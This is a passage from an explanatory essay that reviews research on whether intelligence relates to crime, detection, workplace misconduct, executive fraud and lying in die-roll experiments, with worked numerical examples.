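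The size of the advantage is clearest in a study that has followed 411 boys from a working-class area of South London since 1961, when they were eight or nine. Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023) used its data in *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*. Interviewers asked the boys at 14 and 18 about burglary, stealing vehicles, stealing from vehicles, shoplifting and vandalism. Of the 387 who answered at both ages, 246 admitted at least one of these crimes. By 26, 120 of the 246 had a conviction for some offence and 126 had none. The boys had taken Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the study used to measure non-verbal IQ, between the ages of eight and ten.

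| Boys who admitted offences | Number | Convicted by age 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Low non-verbal IQ | 66 | 65% |
| Medium non-verbal IQ | 127 | 44% |
| High non-verbal IQ | 53 | 40% |
| 1 to 5 offences | 113 | 24% |
| 6 or more offences | 133 | 70% |
| Minor offences only | 137 | 30% |
| At least one serious offence | 109 | 72% |

Boys with high IQ scores clearly escaped conviction more often than boys with low scores. But how much a boy stole and what he stole, cars or sweets, made a bigger difference than his IQ. Once Farrington and colleagues allowed for the number and seriousness of the offences, neither non-verbal nor verbal IQ significantly predicted who escaped. School attainment did, and so did having parents without convictions, taking few risks and growing up in a family without separations.

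Ability may still have mattered. The attainment measure came from school tests in arithmetic, English and verbal reasoning, which have a lot in common with an IQ test. The analysis added predictors one at a time, starting with the strongest, so IQ had little left to explain once attainment was in the model. Farrington and colleagues suggest that boys with high attainment may have used their intelligence to plan offences, think up alibis or talk their way out of trouble. They could not check this because they knew only whether a boy had a conviction, not whether the police had failed to identify him or had let him off.

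That distinction matters because police and prosecutors do not treat all suspects alike. In a Pittsburgh study that Farrington and colleagues cite, 42 percent of the white boys who admitted offences had convictions, compared with 62 percent of the African American boys. A teenager with good marks and supportive parents may get a warning where another gets a court date. If such teenagers also score higher on intelligence tests, they will look skilled at evasion when the real reason is lenient treatment.

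According to Farrington and colleagues, an American survey of more than 11,000 male prisoners identified a group of "high-rate winners", who reported committing many offences but were seldom arrested. They planned more carefully than the others and were more likely to follow victims to a safe place before robbing them. They were also less likely to use heroin, which can leave visible signs of addiction. Planning and staying off heroin may reflect self-control as much as intelligence, and since all these men were in prison, even the high-rate winners had been caught at least once.

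### How far to trust self-reports

All these comparisons depend on people reporting their own offences reasonably accurately. The London study offers a partial check. Of 141 boys who denied all five crimes, eight had a conviction for one of them. Three had reasonable excuses: one had only been a passenger in a stolen vehicle, one had burned a pop festival's fence as firewood, and one had cut the string on some hay bales. The other five had either forgotten or lied.

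Five out of 141 is reassuring, but this check can only expose false denials by boys with convictions. A boy who denied a burglary that nobody solved looks the same in the data as an honest one. If clever offenders are better at avoiding conviction, the check is most likely to miss their false denials.

Intelligence could bias self-reports in either direction. People with good careers may deny more because they have more to lose from a confession, even an anonymous one, while people with good memories may report more because they recall more of what they did years ago. But the bias would have to be very large to account for some of the differences. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Are Less Violent*, summarizes a study in which 16.3 percent of people with IQs of 70 to 79 reported violent behaviour, compared with 2.9 percent of those with IQs of 120 to 129. If the two groups were equally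 violent and the low scorers all told the truth, only about 18 percent of the violent high scorers would have admitted it.

Self-reports and convictions also cover different mixtures of offences. The London boys admitted 4,736 crimes between the ages of 10 and 18, about three quarters of them minor. They admitted roughly 55 minor offences for every conviction for a minor offence, but only nine serious offences for every conviction for a serious one. A survey that adds up offences will therefore mostly measure shoplifting and vandalism, while court records give more weight to burglary and car theft. Since intelligence is less closely linked to minor offences than to serious ones, the link may look weaker in a survey even if the police catch clever and less clever offenders equally often. A fair test has to compare people who have committed similar offences, as Moffitt and Silva did.

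### How much harder to catch they would have to be

If we ignore wrongful convictions, a group's conviction rate is its offending rate multiplied by the chance that an offender is convicted. This formula condenses the chain from opportunity to record.

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 men from the bottom fifth of ability and 1,000 from the top fifth. In the bottom fifth 200 men have a conviction, and in the top fifth 50 do, a ratio of four to one. If half of all offenders in the bottom fifth are convicted, then 400 of those men have offended. The number of offenders in the top fifth depends on how often they are caught and convicted.

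| Chance of conviction for an offender in the top fifth | Offenders in the top fifth | Compared with 400 in the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as the bottom fifth) | 100 | a quarter as many |
| 30% | 167 | about two fifths as many |
| 12.5% | 400 | the same number |
| 8.3% | 600 | half as many again |

Convictions are four times as common in the bottom fifth as in the top fifth. The two groups would have equal numbers of offenders only if offenders in the top fifth were a quarter as likely to be convicted. If they were even less likely than that, the top fifth would have more offenders. This is true whether or not half of the bottom fifth's offenders are convicted, as assumed here.

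In London, 40 percent of the high-scoring boys who admitted offences had a conviction, compared with 65 percent of the low scorers, so the high scorers were about 0.6 times as likely to have one. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where a four-to-one gap in convictions implies a gap of about 2.4 to one in offending. The ratio probably exaggerates how much being clever helps offenders avoid conviction, because the low scorers may have committed more offences, or more serious ones.

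Differences in detection are even less able to explain the results of the Norwegian register study, in which the lowest scorers received a first charge at 6 to 17 times the rate of the highest scorers. To account for the whole gap, the highest-scoring offenders would have to be charged only a sixth to a seventeenth as often as the lowest-scoring offenders. If detection differed as much in Norway as in the London sample, the lowest scorers would still offend roughly four to ten times as often as the highest scorers. The London sample was small and came from one working-class district, so the difference in detection could be larger across a whole country, but it would have to be several times larger to make the offending rates equal.

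Repeat offending also erodes a clever offender's advantage. If each offence carries a separate chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction after n offences is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the risk of conviction per offence is 5 percent for an ordinary thief and 2.5 percent for a clever one. After 10 offences, the ordinary thief has a 40 percent chance of having a conviction and the clever one has a 22 percent chance. After 30 offences, the figures are 79 and 53 percent. As offences accumulate, halving the risk makes proportionally less difference to whether a thief ends up with a record, though it still reduces the number of convictions. In London, 88 percent of the boys who admitted 30 or more offences had a conviction by age 26.

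The moderate version of the hypothesis therefore has some support, and the strong version is very unlikely for theft, burglary and violence. The comparisons did not include crimes that victims do not notice, such as a well-hidden fraud, so this evidence does not show how often clever people get away with them.

### People with genius-level IQs

The best-known evidence that very clever people offend more comes from *Criminal Genius* (2016), by the criminologist James Oleson. He gave a questionnaire about 72 offences, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide, to 465 people with IQs of at least 130 (average 148.7) and a comparison group of 756 (average 115.4). It asked whether they had ever committed each offence, how often, and whether they had been arrested or convicted for it. Oleson also held follow-up interviews with 44 of the high-IQ group, some of them in prison and others who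 claimed never to have been caught.

The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences. According to the news site Quartz, these included arson, fraud, kidnapping, trespassing and breach of copyright, and the group had significantly fewer convictions per reported offence. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, examined eight violent crimes separately. The high-IQ group reported more violence and more arrests than the comparison group, but fewer convictions. If those answers are accurate, intelligence may have helped these people avoid conviction more than it helped them avoid arrest.

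One of the imprisoned interviewees in Oleson's *High-IQ Crime* robbed his first bank at 43, after losing his job at a management consulting firm. He says he began with a feasibility study of the likely returns and chose a method that relied on accurate timing. He was caught at the third bank, which he had already decided would be his last. Detectives told him that if he had escaped that day, they would probably never have caught him.

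Oleson's results are hard to generalize because of how he recruited his participants. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a single society for people who score in the top 0.1 percent. Marvelli (2017), in a review of *Criminal Genius*, notes that Oleson tried to recruit from several other high-IQ societies and failed. People who join such a society may differ from equally intelligent people who don't, perhaps because they feel more isolated. Oleson thinks that isolation and weak ties to others help explain high-IQ crime. The rest of the group came from elite universities and from prisons in Britain and the United States. The comparison group consisted of students on a distance-learning course and included no prisoners. Recruiting prisoners for only one group makes that group look more criminal, especially for serious offences.

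People also chose whether to reply, and those with offences to report may have been more likely to do so. In *Gender Disparity in Criminal Offenses Among Persons of High IQ* (2006), Monk-Turner, Oleson and colleagues sent a questionnaire about the same 72 offences to 580 people at an elite university, and only 133 returned it. A few extreme claims can also distort averages in a sample of this size, and one of Oleson's interviewees claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders.

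The measurements also have problems. Oleson did not have IQ test results for everyone, so he estimated some scores from achievement tests, education, occupation or group membership. He surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the comparison group in 2004, which matters for offences such as hacking and illegal copying. Some of the offences are also very common. The share of people who had ever committed a white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points with each ten-point band of IQ in Oleson's data, but that category includes copying copyrighted material and forging a signature as well as tax offences and the use of inside information.

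Oleson's findings conflict less with the register studies than they seem to. If IQ scores follow the bell curve, only about a dozen men in a cohort of 20,000 would score 149 or higher. The Finnish data therefore could not show how often such men offend, although they suggested that the decline in offending levels off or slightly reverses at the top. The criminologist Joseph Schwartz told Quartz that rates in the highest IQ category were slightly raised but still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores. Oleson's comparison group was well above average, so his study can't show how very clever people compare with the population as a whole or with people of low ability.

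### Hackers and psychopaths

Some computer crime takes real technical skill, and that skill may also help offenders avoid arrest. Studies based on police files would then underrepresent clever offenders, because they include only people who were arrested. As an invented example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 computer criminals use ready-made tools and half of them are caught, while the other 200 write their own programs and only 5 percent are caught. The police will have arrested 400 of the first group and 10 of the second, so skilled programmers make up a fifth of the offenders but only about 2 percent of the people available for study.

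Comparing arrested hackers with burglars, law-abiding people or their own siblings can't correct this, because each comparison still leaves out hackers who were never arrested. If arrested hackers did score higher than arrested burglars, the reason could simply be that computer crime requires more ability than burglary. The difference would not show that able people are more inclined to crime in general.

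The idea of the brilliant psychopath owes much to fiction. Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. *The Hannibal Lecter Myth* (DeLisi, Vaughn and colleagues, 2010), a study of psychopathy and verbal intelligence, takes its name from the most famous example. If psychopathic traits helped people to deceive the police, offenders who have them should be arrested less often. *Psychopathic personality traits and the successful criminal* (Boccio and Beaver, 2018) tested this and found that the traits generally made no difference to the likelihood of arrest. A talent for manipulation might help an offender in a police interview, but impulsiveness makes him more likely to be interviewed in the first place. In the London study, boys who took few risks were more likely to escape conviction.

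## Misconduct at work and in business

Most misconduct at work never reaches the police. Organizational psychologists study it as counterproductive work behavior (CWB), voluntary conduct that harms an employer or the people who work there. For example, a warehouse worker engages in CWB by throwing a crate in a temper, but not by dropping one accidentally. Researchers usually distinguish organizational CWB, such as theft, sabotage and unexcused absence, from interpersonal CWB, such as insulting colleagues or fighting with them.

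CWB overlaps with crime but is mostly much milder. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 930 New Zealanders aged 26 about what they had done at work in the past year. About half had been late, 34 percent had given a false excuse for time off, such as illness, 17 percent had stolen things such as office supplies or tools, and 1 percent had stolen money. Most of these acts break rules, and a false excuse also involves concealment. An argument with the boss counts as CWB too, though it may break no rule. Since intelligence is less closely linked to minor offences than to serious ones, it is probably less closely linked to CWB than to burglary or violence.

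### Three ways to count misconduct

Researchers can ask workers about their own conduct, ask supervisors to rate it, or look it up in personnel records. Workers know about misconduct that nobody else noticed, but they may not admit to it, especially if they think their employer will see their answers. Supervisors see only part of what goes on, and they may be lenient towards people whose work they value. This leniency could favour abler people, who do somewhat better work on average. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis of 153 samples with 40,740 people, puts the correlation between ability and overall job performance at .16. Personnel records cover only the misconduct that somebody noticed, reported and wrote up.

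The apparent link between intelligence and misconduct can depend on how misconduct is measured. Suppose a firm has 200 workers with above-average test scores and 200 with below-average scores, and 60 in each group steal supplies. Supervisors notice 20 of the higher-scoring thieves and 30 of the lower-scoring ones, and they file formal reports on 5 and 15 of them, respectively. A survey with honest answers would show no link between ability and theft. Supervisors' ratings would show a modest link, and in the formal records lower-scoring workers would appear three times as likely to steal. A link that appears in records but not in self-reports is therefore a sign of differential detection, in workplace research as in criminology.

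### Whether abler employees misbehave less

Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007) conducted the first study devoted to ability and counterproductive work behavior, *Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors*. They compared the test scores of a large group of applicants for law enforcement jobs with organizational records of formal incidents, such as destruction of property and physical violence. Applicants with higher scores had fewer incidents. Corgnet, Hernán Gonzalez and Mateo (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection and the Diligent Worker*, give the correlations as −.21 for destruction of property and −.36 for physical violence. The first is close to the typical figure for crime, and the second is stronger.

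Educational attainment did not predict incidents, so schooling probably does not explain the result. However, applicants for the same kind of job may differ too little in education for a link to show. The reliance on formal records is a bigger problem, because an intelligent police officer with a clean file may have misbehaved and avoided being written up.

Roberts and colleagues published the opposite finding in the same year. They used the Dunedin birth cohort, in which Moffitt and Silva had earlier found lower IQs among delinquent 13-year-olds. By age 26, cohort members with higher childhood IQs reported slightly more misconduct at work (r = .10). The correlation came mainly from using things such as the telephone, the copier or a company car without permission (.15), stealing things (.11) and stealing money (.09). Correlations with lateness, false excuses, false timesheets and deliberate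 damage were close to zero.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that people with high IQs may feel more entitled to help themselves, or may get jobs with more to take. They note that a sheep shearer or a slaughterer has little opportunity to misuse a photocopier. This second explanation fits the kinds of misconduct that rose with IQ, but their own data support it only weakly. Controlling for job level (including prestige, complexity and pay), autonomy, and power over staff and pay barely changed the coefficient for childhood IQ, which went from .07 to .08. However, these measures may not capture the opportunity to steal, since a job can be well paid and complex but offer nothing worth taking.

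*A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between General Mental Ability and Nontask Performance* (Gonzalez-Mule, Mount and Oh, 2014) pooled 35 estimates and found a correlation of −.02, effectively zero, between general mental ability and counterproductive work behavior (CWB) after correcting for measurement error. The five main personality traits together predicted misconduct far better than ability did.

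The result varied with the source of the information. According to Harris (2020), in *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality*, self-reports showed essentially no link between intelligence and misconduct, while other people's ratings and objective records showed a slightly negative one. Differential detection would produce this pattern, but accounts conflict on whether the small negative link is significant. Harris writes that the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, calls the negative link significant once the analysis leaves out self-ratings.

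Supervisors' ratings could also show a negative link between intelligence and misconduct because supervisors think well of able workers and judge their conduct more favorably. Gonzalez-Mule and colleagues thought this unlikely because supervisors' ratings and objective records gave much the same result. But supervisors often decide what goes into a worker's file, so the two measures may share the same bias.

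Harris reports that the meta-analysis found a small but significant negative link between ability and misconduct in police samples and none in other samples. But every police sample used objective records of misconduct, so these studies cannot show whether ability restrains police officers in particular or whether any group of workers would show the same link if researchers used their records.

Range restriction alone can't explain why a link found in the general population disappears among employees. If the true correlation were −.20, hiring would have to narrow the standard deviation of IQ scores from 15 points to about 1.5 to bring the correlation down to −.02. No ordinary workforce is that uniform. Employers also select on other traits, though, and this may matter more.

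Corgnet and colleagues measured slacking directly in a laboratory experiment, without relying on self-reports or supervisors. They put students into virtual firms and had them add up tables of 36 numbers without pen or calculator for an hour and 40 minutes. Each correct total earned 40 cents, and each wrong one cost 20. In most versions of the experiment, the members of a firm shared its earnings equally, so a student who slacked off bore only a fraction of the firm's loss. Participants could switch to an internet browser whenever they liked, and the software logged how long they spent there.

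The 264 students who later took ability and personality tests had spent an average of 10 percent of their time online. Those who did better on the cognitive reflection test spent less time browsing, but SAT scores, college grades and an addition test didn't predict browsing. If the reflection test partly measures a habit of checking one's first impulse, that habit may have kept students working. However, the instructions allowed browsing, so the students weren't breaking a rule. The experiment measured resistance to distraction, and employees who resist distraction may still steal or lie.

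There is little other evidence to settle the matter. In *Do general mental ability and narrow abilities predict counterproductive work behavior?*, Nye and Wee (2025) still describe research directly linking ability to counterproductive work behavior as relatively scarce.

### Ability as a restraint on impulse

The usual theory is that people with higher mental ability foresee the consequences of misconduct and hold back. In *Revisiting the Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior*, Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter (2024) argue that earlier researchers looked for the wrong pattern. If the theory is right, ability should mainly affect people who are inclined to misbehave, because others have no urge to restrain. An average over all employees may therefore hide the effect.

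They measured this inclination with what psychologists call *stability*, a combination of the personality traits conscientiousness, agreeableness (a tendency to cooperate and get on with others) and emotional stability. People who score low on all three tend to act on impulse.

The researchers surveyed 1,412 full-time American workers in 2016 and 1,241 in 2020. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so that the workers would have no reason to fear their employers seeing the answers. Participants filled out personality questionnaires and reported how often they engaged in various kinds of misconduct, from never to daily. The researchers used only self-reports of misconduct to avoid differential detection. Participants also solved matrix puzzles similar to Raven's, and the 2020 group took a verbal reasoning test.

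Their model of misconduct is

misconduct = b₀ + b₁A + b₂S + b₃(A × S)

where A is a person's ability and S is their stability, each measured in standard deviations from the average. One more standard deviation of ability changes the predicted misconduct by b₁ + b₃S, so the effect of ability depends on stability. In the 2020 sample b₁ was −0.17 and b₃ was 0.14. For somebody one standard deviation below average in stability, the effect is −0.17 − 0.14, or −0.31.

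The table shows how much misconduct changed, in standard deviations, with each additional standard deviation of ability.

| Worker's stability | 2016 sample | 2020 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Average | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

Among impulsive workers in 2020, those with IQs 15 points higher had about a third of a standard deviation less misconduct, but among very stable workers, the same IQ gap corresponded to practically no difference.

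Harris-Watson and colleagues conclude that ability restrains misconduct *only* among people with low stability, but the 2016 and 2020 samples together better support a weaker conclusion, that the less stable a person is, the more ability restrains misconduct. The 2016 results fit the stronger conclusion, since the effect was significant only for workers at least 0.58 standard deviations below average in stability, or about 28 percent of people if stability follows a bell curve. But in 2020 the effect was significant for everybody up to 0.80 standard deviations above average, or about 79 percent.

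The results were also less consistent for organizational misconduct considered separately. In 2016, ability did not significantly reduce it even among workers with low stability, and among very stable workers, those with higher ability reported slightly more of it. The researchers suggest that these workers may have seen a long break as a sensible way to cope with stress. They did not find this pattern in 2020, so it may have been due to chance.

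Stability predicted misconduct far better than its interaction with ability did. Stability correlated with misconduct at −.41 in the first sample and −.47 in the second, while the interaction explained only an extra 0.5 and 1.8 percent of the variation.

Careless answers could also have produced part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the puzzles and appear less stable than most people. They will also report more misconduct, because most people answer "never" or close to it. The researchers checked for inattention and removed 40 percent of respondents in 2016 and 26 percent in 2020. Any careless respondents who remained would make low ability and low stability look like an especially bad combination.

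### Why offices and courtrooms might give different answers

If ability mainly restrains impulsive people, its link with misconduct should be stronger in groups that contain more of them. Employers tend to reject impulsive people at interview or lose them within a few months, whereas criminologists often study adolescents, whose self-control is still developing. Fradera notes that people of low ability who get into serious trouble when young may also be missing from workplaces.

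If the relation in the 2020 figures held everywhere, the average effect of ability would be only −0.03 in a workforce whose average stability was one standard deviation above the population's, and −0.31 in a group one standard deviation below it. Researchers could then find almost no effect among employees and a clear one among young offenders, even though the same relation held in both groups.

Criminal records offer some support for the idea. Åkerlund and colleagues found that impatience was more strongly linked to crime among Swedish boys of below-average ability. This interaction also means that low ability was more strongly linked to crime among impatient boys. Similarly, the meta-analysis of protective factors found a larger benefit of intelligence in high-risk groups than in low-risk ones.

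Other findings do not fit the proposed interaction. Among Swedish conscripts, higher ability predicted fewer convictions to much the same degree whether or not a parent had a criminal record, though a parent's record is only a rough guide to a son's temperament. Harris-Watson and colleagues also cite a study of boys in which verbal intelligence was more closely related to aggression among those with good self-regulation, the reverse of what they would predict. They call for a direct test of the interaction on deviant behaviour outside work. Until someone runs that test, the interaction remains a plausible way to reconcile the two bodies of research, alongside differences in how serious the misconduct is and how researchers measure it.

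### Offences that need a position

A survey of ordinary employees can show who takes printer paper home but not who falsifies a company's accounts, because hardly any participants are in a position to falsify them. The register studies of crime have a similar gap, and Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few.

Insider trading is one of the offences that a person must hold a certain position to commit. Directors and executives may usually buy and sell shares in their own company, but they may not trade on important information that the public lacks. An executive who sells just before bad news comes out avoids a loss at the expense of whoever bought the shares. Trading records are a poor guide to who has done this, because some people sell at the right moment by luck, and an insider who tips off a friend leaves no trace of it in their own trades.

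Financial reporting gives executives subtler opportunities. In Sweden, researchers can link the intelligence tests that men took at conscription to the accounts of the firms they later ran. *CEO IQ and Accounting Conservatism in Private Firms* (Kaiser, 2026) does this for private companies from 2006 to 2017. Accounting is conservative when a firm requires stronger evidence to record good news than to record bad news. Suppose a company learns that a customer will probably never pay a debt of 2 million kronor, and that it will probably win 2 million in a lawsuit. A conservative accountant records the loss at once but waits for the verdict before recording the gain. Conservative accounting makes it harder for managers to exaggerate profits or hide bad news from lenders.

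Kaiser had reasons to expect either result. Intelligent chief executives might foresee losses more accurately, understand why banks want to hear about them and be less overconfident. But they might also use their forecasting skill to shift profits between years, delaying a loss when the firm was about to renegotiate its loans. On average, firms whose chief executives had higher IQs accounted more conservatively. The link was stronger in firms with more debt and in firms that used Sweden's simplified, rule-based accounting frameworks.

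This counts against the idea that clever executives make the accounts look better than they should, but it is weak evidence about fraud, because a firm can be more or less conservative without breaking any rule. Conservatism can also be in a firm's interest. A firm that depends on banks has good reason to win their trust with conservative accounts, and in some tax systems recording a loss early reduces or postpones the tax bill, so the same accounts would be part of legal tax minimization.

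Other researchers have estimated managers' ability from how efficiently their firms turn resources into revenue. Kaiser cites Demerjian and colleagues (2013), who found that abler managers reported higher-quality earnings, and Haider and colleagues (2021), who found that abler managers used more conservative accounting. Efficiency is not the same as intelligence, and it reflects the firm's circumstances as well as the manager's talent. Inventing sales also makes a firm look more efficient, but this should make managers who misreport appear abler than they are, so it probably doesn't explain why abler managers' accounts were better.

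Success seems to have a different effect from intelligence. Kaiser reports that Francis and colleagues (2008) found lower earnings quality at firms with well-known chief executives, and Qian and colleagues (2024) found that chief executives who won awards reported less conservatively afterwards. A famous executive has a reputation to protect and may face less scrutiny. People who remember scandals involving celebrated executives may be mistaking the effects of status for the effects of intelligence.

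### Why fraudsters can be cleverer than average

Large frauds usually require a senior post, and senior posts tend to go to able people. The people who commit such frauds can therefore have above-average IQs even if intelligence makes each of them less likely to do it. For an offence that is possible only in a certain post,

P(fraud | IQ) = P(post | IQ) × P(fraud | post, IQ)

The first factor on the right is the chance that somebody with a given IQ gets the post, and the second is the chance that they commit fraud once they have it. If the first rises with IQ faster than the second falls, fraud will be more common among people with high IQs.

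This invented example uses a population of 100,000 with normally distributed IQ scores.

| IQ | People | Hold a senior post | Commit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 (average 88) | 50,000 | 100 (0.2%) | 10 (10% of post-holders) |
| 100 to 115 (average 107) | 34,000 | 340 (1%) | 17 (5%) |
| Above 115 (average 123) | 16,000 | 800 (5%) | 24 (3%) |

People with IQs above 115 are 25 times as likely to get a post as people with IQs below 100, but less than a third as likely to commit fraud once they have one. As a result, 24 of the 16,000 people in the top group commit fraud (0.15 percent), compared with 10 of the 50,000 in the bottom group (0.02 percent). The top group's overall rate is seven and a half times as high.

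The 51 fraudsters in the example have an average IQ of about 111, about 5 points below the average of about 116 for everyone in senior posts. Their honest colleagues are a better comparison than the general public. A researcher who tested the fraudsters in prison and compared them with the public would find them cleverer than average and might conclude that intelligence leads to fraud.

The same reasoning applies to Oleson's finding that white-collar offences became somewhat more common as IQ rose. People need access to inside information to misuse it, and those with higher IQs probably have that access more often. Opportunity may also explain part of the difference between the Dunedin study and studies within a single occupation. Police recruits in the same force have roughly similar access to things worth stealing, whereas a whole birth cohort includes people whose jobs give them different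 opportunities, such as abattoir workers and employees with company cars.

Comparing people who hold similar posts removes this problem but can create another, because the way people reach the top may itself link ability with honesty. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, half of them able and half less able, and 20 percent of each half are unscrupulous. The firm promotes 20 percent of the able employees, whether or not they are honest. Among the less able, it promotes 5 percent of the honest employees and 20 percent of the unscrupulous ones, who get ahead by taking credit for other people's work.

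Of the 100 able managers, 20 are unscrupulous, compared with 20 of the 40 less able managers. Anybody who studied only the managers would find dishonesty two and a half times as common among the less able, although ability and dishonesty were unrelated before the promotions. A similar process could explain some of the cautious accounting that Kaiser found under high-IQ chief executives, if those with lower scores more often owed their positions to risk-taking or ruthlessness. Ruling this out would require data on people's intelligence and on their honesty before they were promoted.

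## Lying and cheating when nobody can check

Criminal and personnel records reflect people's opportunities, skill and luck as well as their willingness to break a rule. An experimenter can remove most of these other influences by giving everyone the same chance to lie for a reward and ensuring that every lie succeeds with practically no risk of detection. Differences between people should then come from the decision to lie, so these experiments come closer than any records to measuring willingness to break rules. But the lies are small and quick, and someone who adds two points to a die roll may be unwilling to rob a shop.

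### The private die roll

A common method, which the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, uses a single die. The experimenter tells the participant that the reward depends on the number rolled. The participant rolls the die in private and reports a number. The experimenter pays according to the report and never learns what the die showed.

A report of 6 proves nothing about the person who makes it, because one honest person in six will roll a 6. In a large group, though, honest reports would spread about evenly over the six numbers and average 3.5. Suppose that a share c of the group would report a 6 whatever they rolled, and everybody else tells the truth. The average report would then be

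3.5 × (1 − c) + 6c = 3.5 + 2.5c

so an average of 4 would mean that a fifth of the group were liars of this kind. Most real liars are more modest. Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty (2022), in *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, cite a meta-analysis of 393 experiments with dice, coins and self-marked puzzles, in which only a few people cheated as much as they could.

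Chance also makes any link with intelligence harder to detect. Honestly reported rolls have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a group of 30 honest people would average more than 3.8 about one time in six, and luck in a small study can easily look like lying. Even in a large study, test scores will correlate less strongly with the reported rolls than with people's willingness to lie, because much of the variation in the reports is random.

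Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 284 students in and around Delhi a set of puzzles that, unknown to the students, had no solutions. The students then reported how many they had solved. Anyone who claimed to have solved one was either cheating or mistaken, so the researchers could measure each student's dishonesty.

### Soldiers who wanted to go home early

The best-known evidence that more able people lie less comes from the Israeli army. Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, ran the die-roll task with 427 soldiers in their first year of compulsory service. Each unit's cadet coordinator called the soldiers in one at a time and explained the rules. Each soldier rolled a die out of the coordinator's sight, reported the number and left by a second door, so that nobody could talk to those still waiting. For each point reported, the soldier could leave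 the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. The median soldier valued half an hour at 30 shekels (about $9), when a combat soldier earned 700 shekels a month.

The soldiers reported an average roll of 3.87. The average of 427 honest reports would rarely exceed 3.7, so some soldiers were lying. The reports included too few 1s and 2s and too many 4s and 5s, but no more 6s than a fair die would produce. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that soldiers avoided claiming a 6 because their comrades would notice anyone who left three hours early.

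The researchers also obtained the soldiers' army entrance scores without telling them. These scores run from 41 to 56, and a score of 52 or higher makes a soldier eligible for officer training. Soldiers below 52 reported an average of 4.21, while those at 52 or above reported an average of 3.5, exactly the average expected from honest reporting. Reports were on average 0.13 lower for each extra point on the entrance score, which works out to a correlation of about −.20.

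Some high scorers may have lied even though their reports averaged 3.5. Only 12 percent of them reported a 6, when about 17 percent would be expected to roll one. Some may have rolled a 6 but reported a lower number to avoid looking like cheats, which would have offset some lying by others.

The entrance score also measures things other than intelligence. For men, half of it comes from computerized tests, a third from a personal interview and the rest from their schooling. Women have no interview, and their tests count for 60 percent. The interviewers try to judge whether a man is honest, and the computerized tests include questions on honesty as well as ability. So the score might predict honest reports because the army is good at spotting honest people.

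Soldiers with high scores might also have held back from lying because they hoped to become officers, or out of gratitude to an army that had rated them well. To test the gratitude explanation, the researchers asked 217 of the soldiers what they thought their score was. Fewer than half of those who claimed to know got it right. If gratitude or resentment had affected the soldiers' reports, the score a soldier believed he had should have predicted what he reported, but only his true score did.

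To separate ability from other factors, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the task with 156 civilians in a Jerusalem shopping mall, all of whom had finished their military service. Each point was worth 10 shekels in cash. The civilians also took a 12-question version of Raven's matrices and the original three-question cognitive reflection test.

| Correct answers on the matrices | People | Average report | Reported a 6 |
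|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40 | 4.98 | 48% |
| 10 | 28 | 4.50 | 21% |
| 11 | 43 | 3.65 | 12% |
| 12 | 45 | 3.78 | 11% |
| *Expected from honest reports* | | *3.50* | *17%* |

The pattern was similar for cognitive reflection. Of those who got all three questions wrong, 41.5 percent reported a 6, compared with 7.7 percent of those who got all three right. Holding income and education constant made little difference. What the civilians said about their own truthfulness did not predict their reports, and 18 percent contradicted themselves when asked the same question twice in different words.

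These differences are large, and they rest on a more direct measure of ability than the army's score. But more than half of the civilians got 11 or 12 of the matrices right, so the test could not separate the fairly able from the very able. The civilians' scores on this short test also had a surprisingly high correlation, .80, with entrance scores from years earlier, even though those scores included schooling and, for men, an interview. A replication with a longer test would be useful.

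### Why abler people might report honestly

Ruffle and Tobol think the explanation is that the gain from reporting a 6 is obvious to everybody, while the drawbacks take some thought. Somebody who stops to think may realize that falsely claiming a 6 would mean seeing themselves as a cheat, and decide that the extra shekels are not worth it. Ruffle and Tobol cite an experiment in which people lied more under time pressure, which fits this account. Able people may also recognize more quickly that the task is a test of honesty and follow the usual norm.

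They also mention that a thoughtful participant may wonder whether there is a hidden camera. If so, the experiment has not removed the fear of detection for everyone, and some of the high scorers' apparent honesty is caution.

In another version of the task, the mind game, participants think of a number before they roll and afterwards say only whether the die matched it. A camera can't record the number they thought of, so even participants who suspect surveillance can lie safely. Kaushik and colleagues report that the economists Kajackite and Gneezy compared the two versions and found that people lied more in the mind game at every level of reward. Some participants in the ordinary task evidently hold back for fear of exposure. If these are mostly the more intelligent ones, the link between intelligence and honesty should be weaker in the mind game.

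Ruffle and Tobol do not expect their result to hold everywhere. They suggest that more able people might be the first to notice and take an opportunity to lie when the downsides are obvious and the benefits are hard to see. They also expect able people to face more and larger temptations during a successful career.

### Experiments that found something else

In the working paper *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021), Drouvelis and Pearce tested whether it matters who gains from a lie. They compared people with high and low scores on a Raven test in the die-roll task, where participants earned money either for themselves or for a charity. High scorers were honest when the money was for themselves, but their aversion to lying vanished when it went to charity. They called intelligence a key characteristic of misbehaviour.

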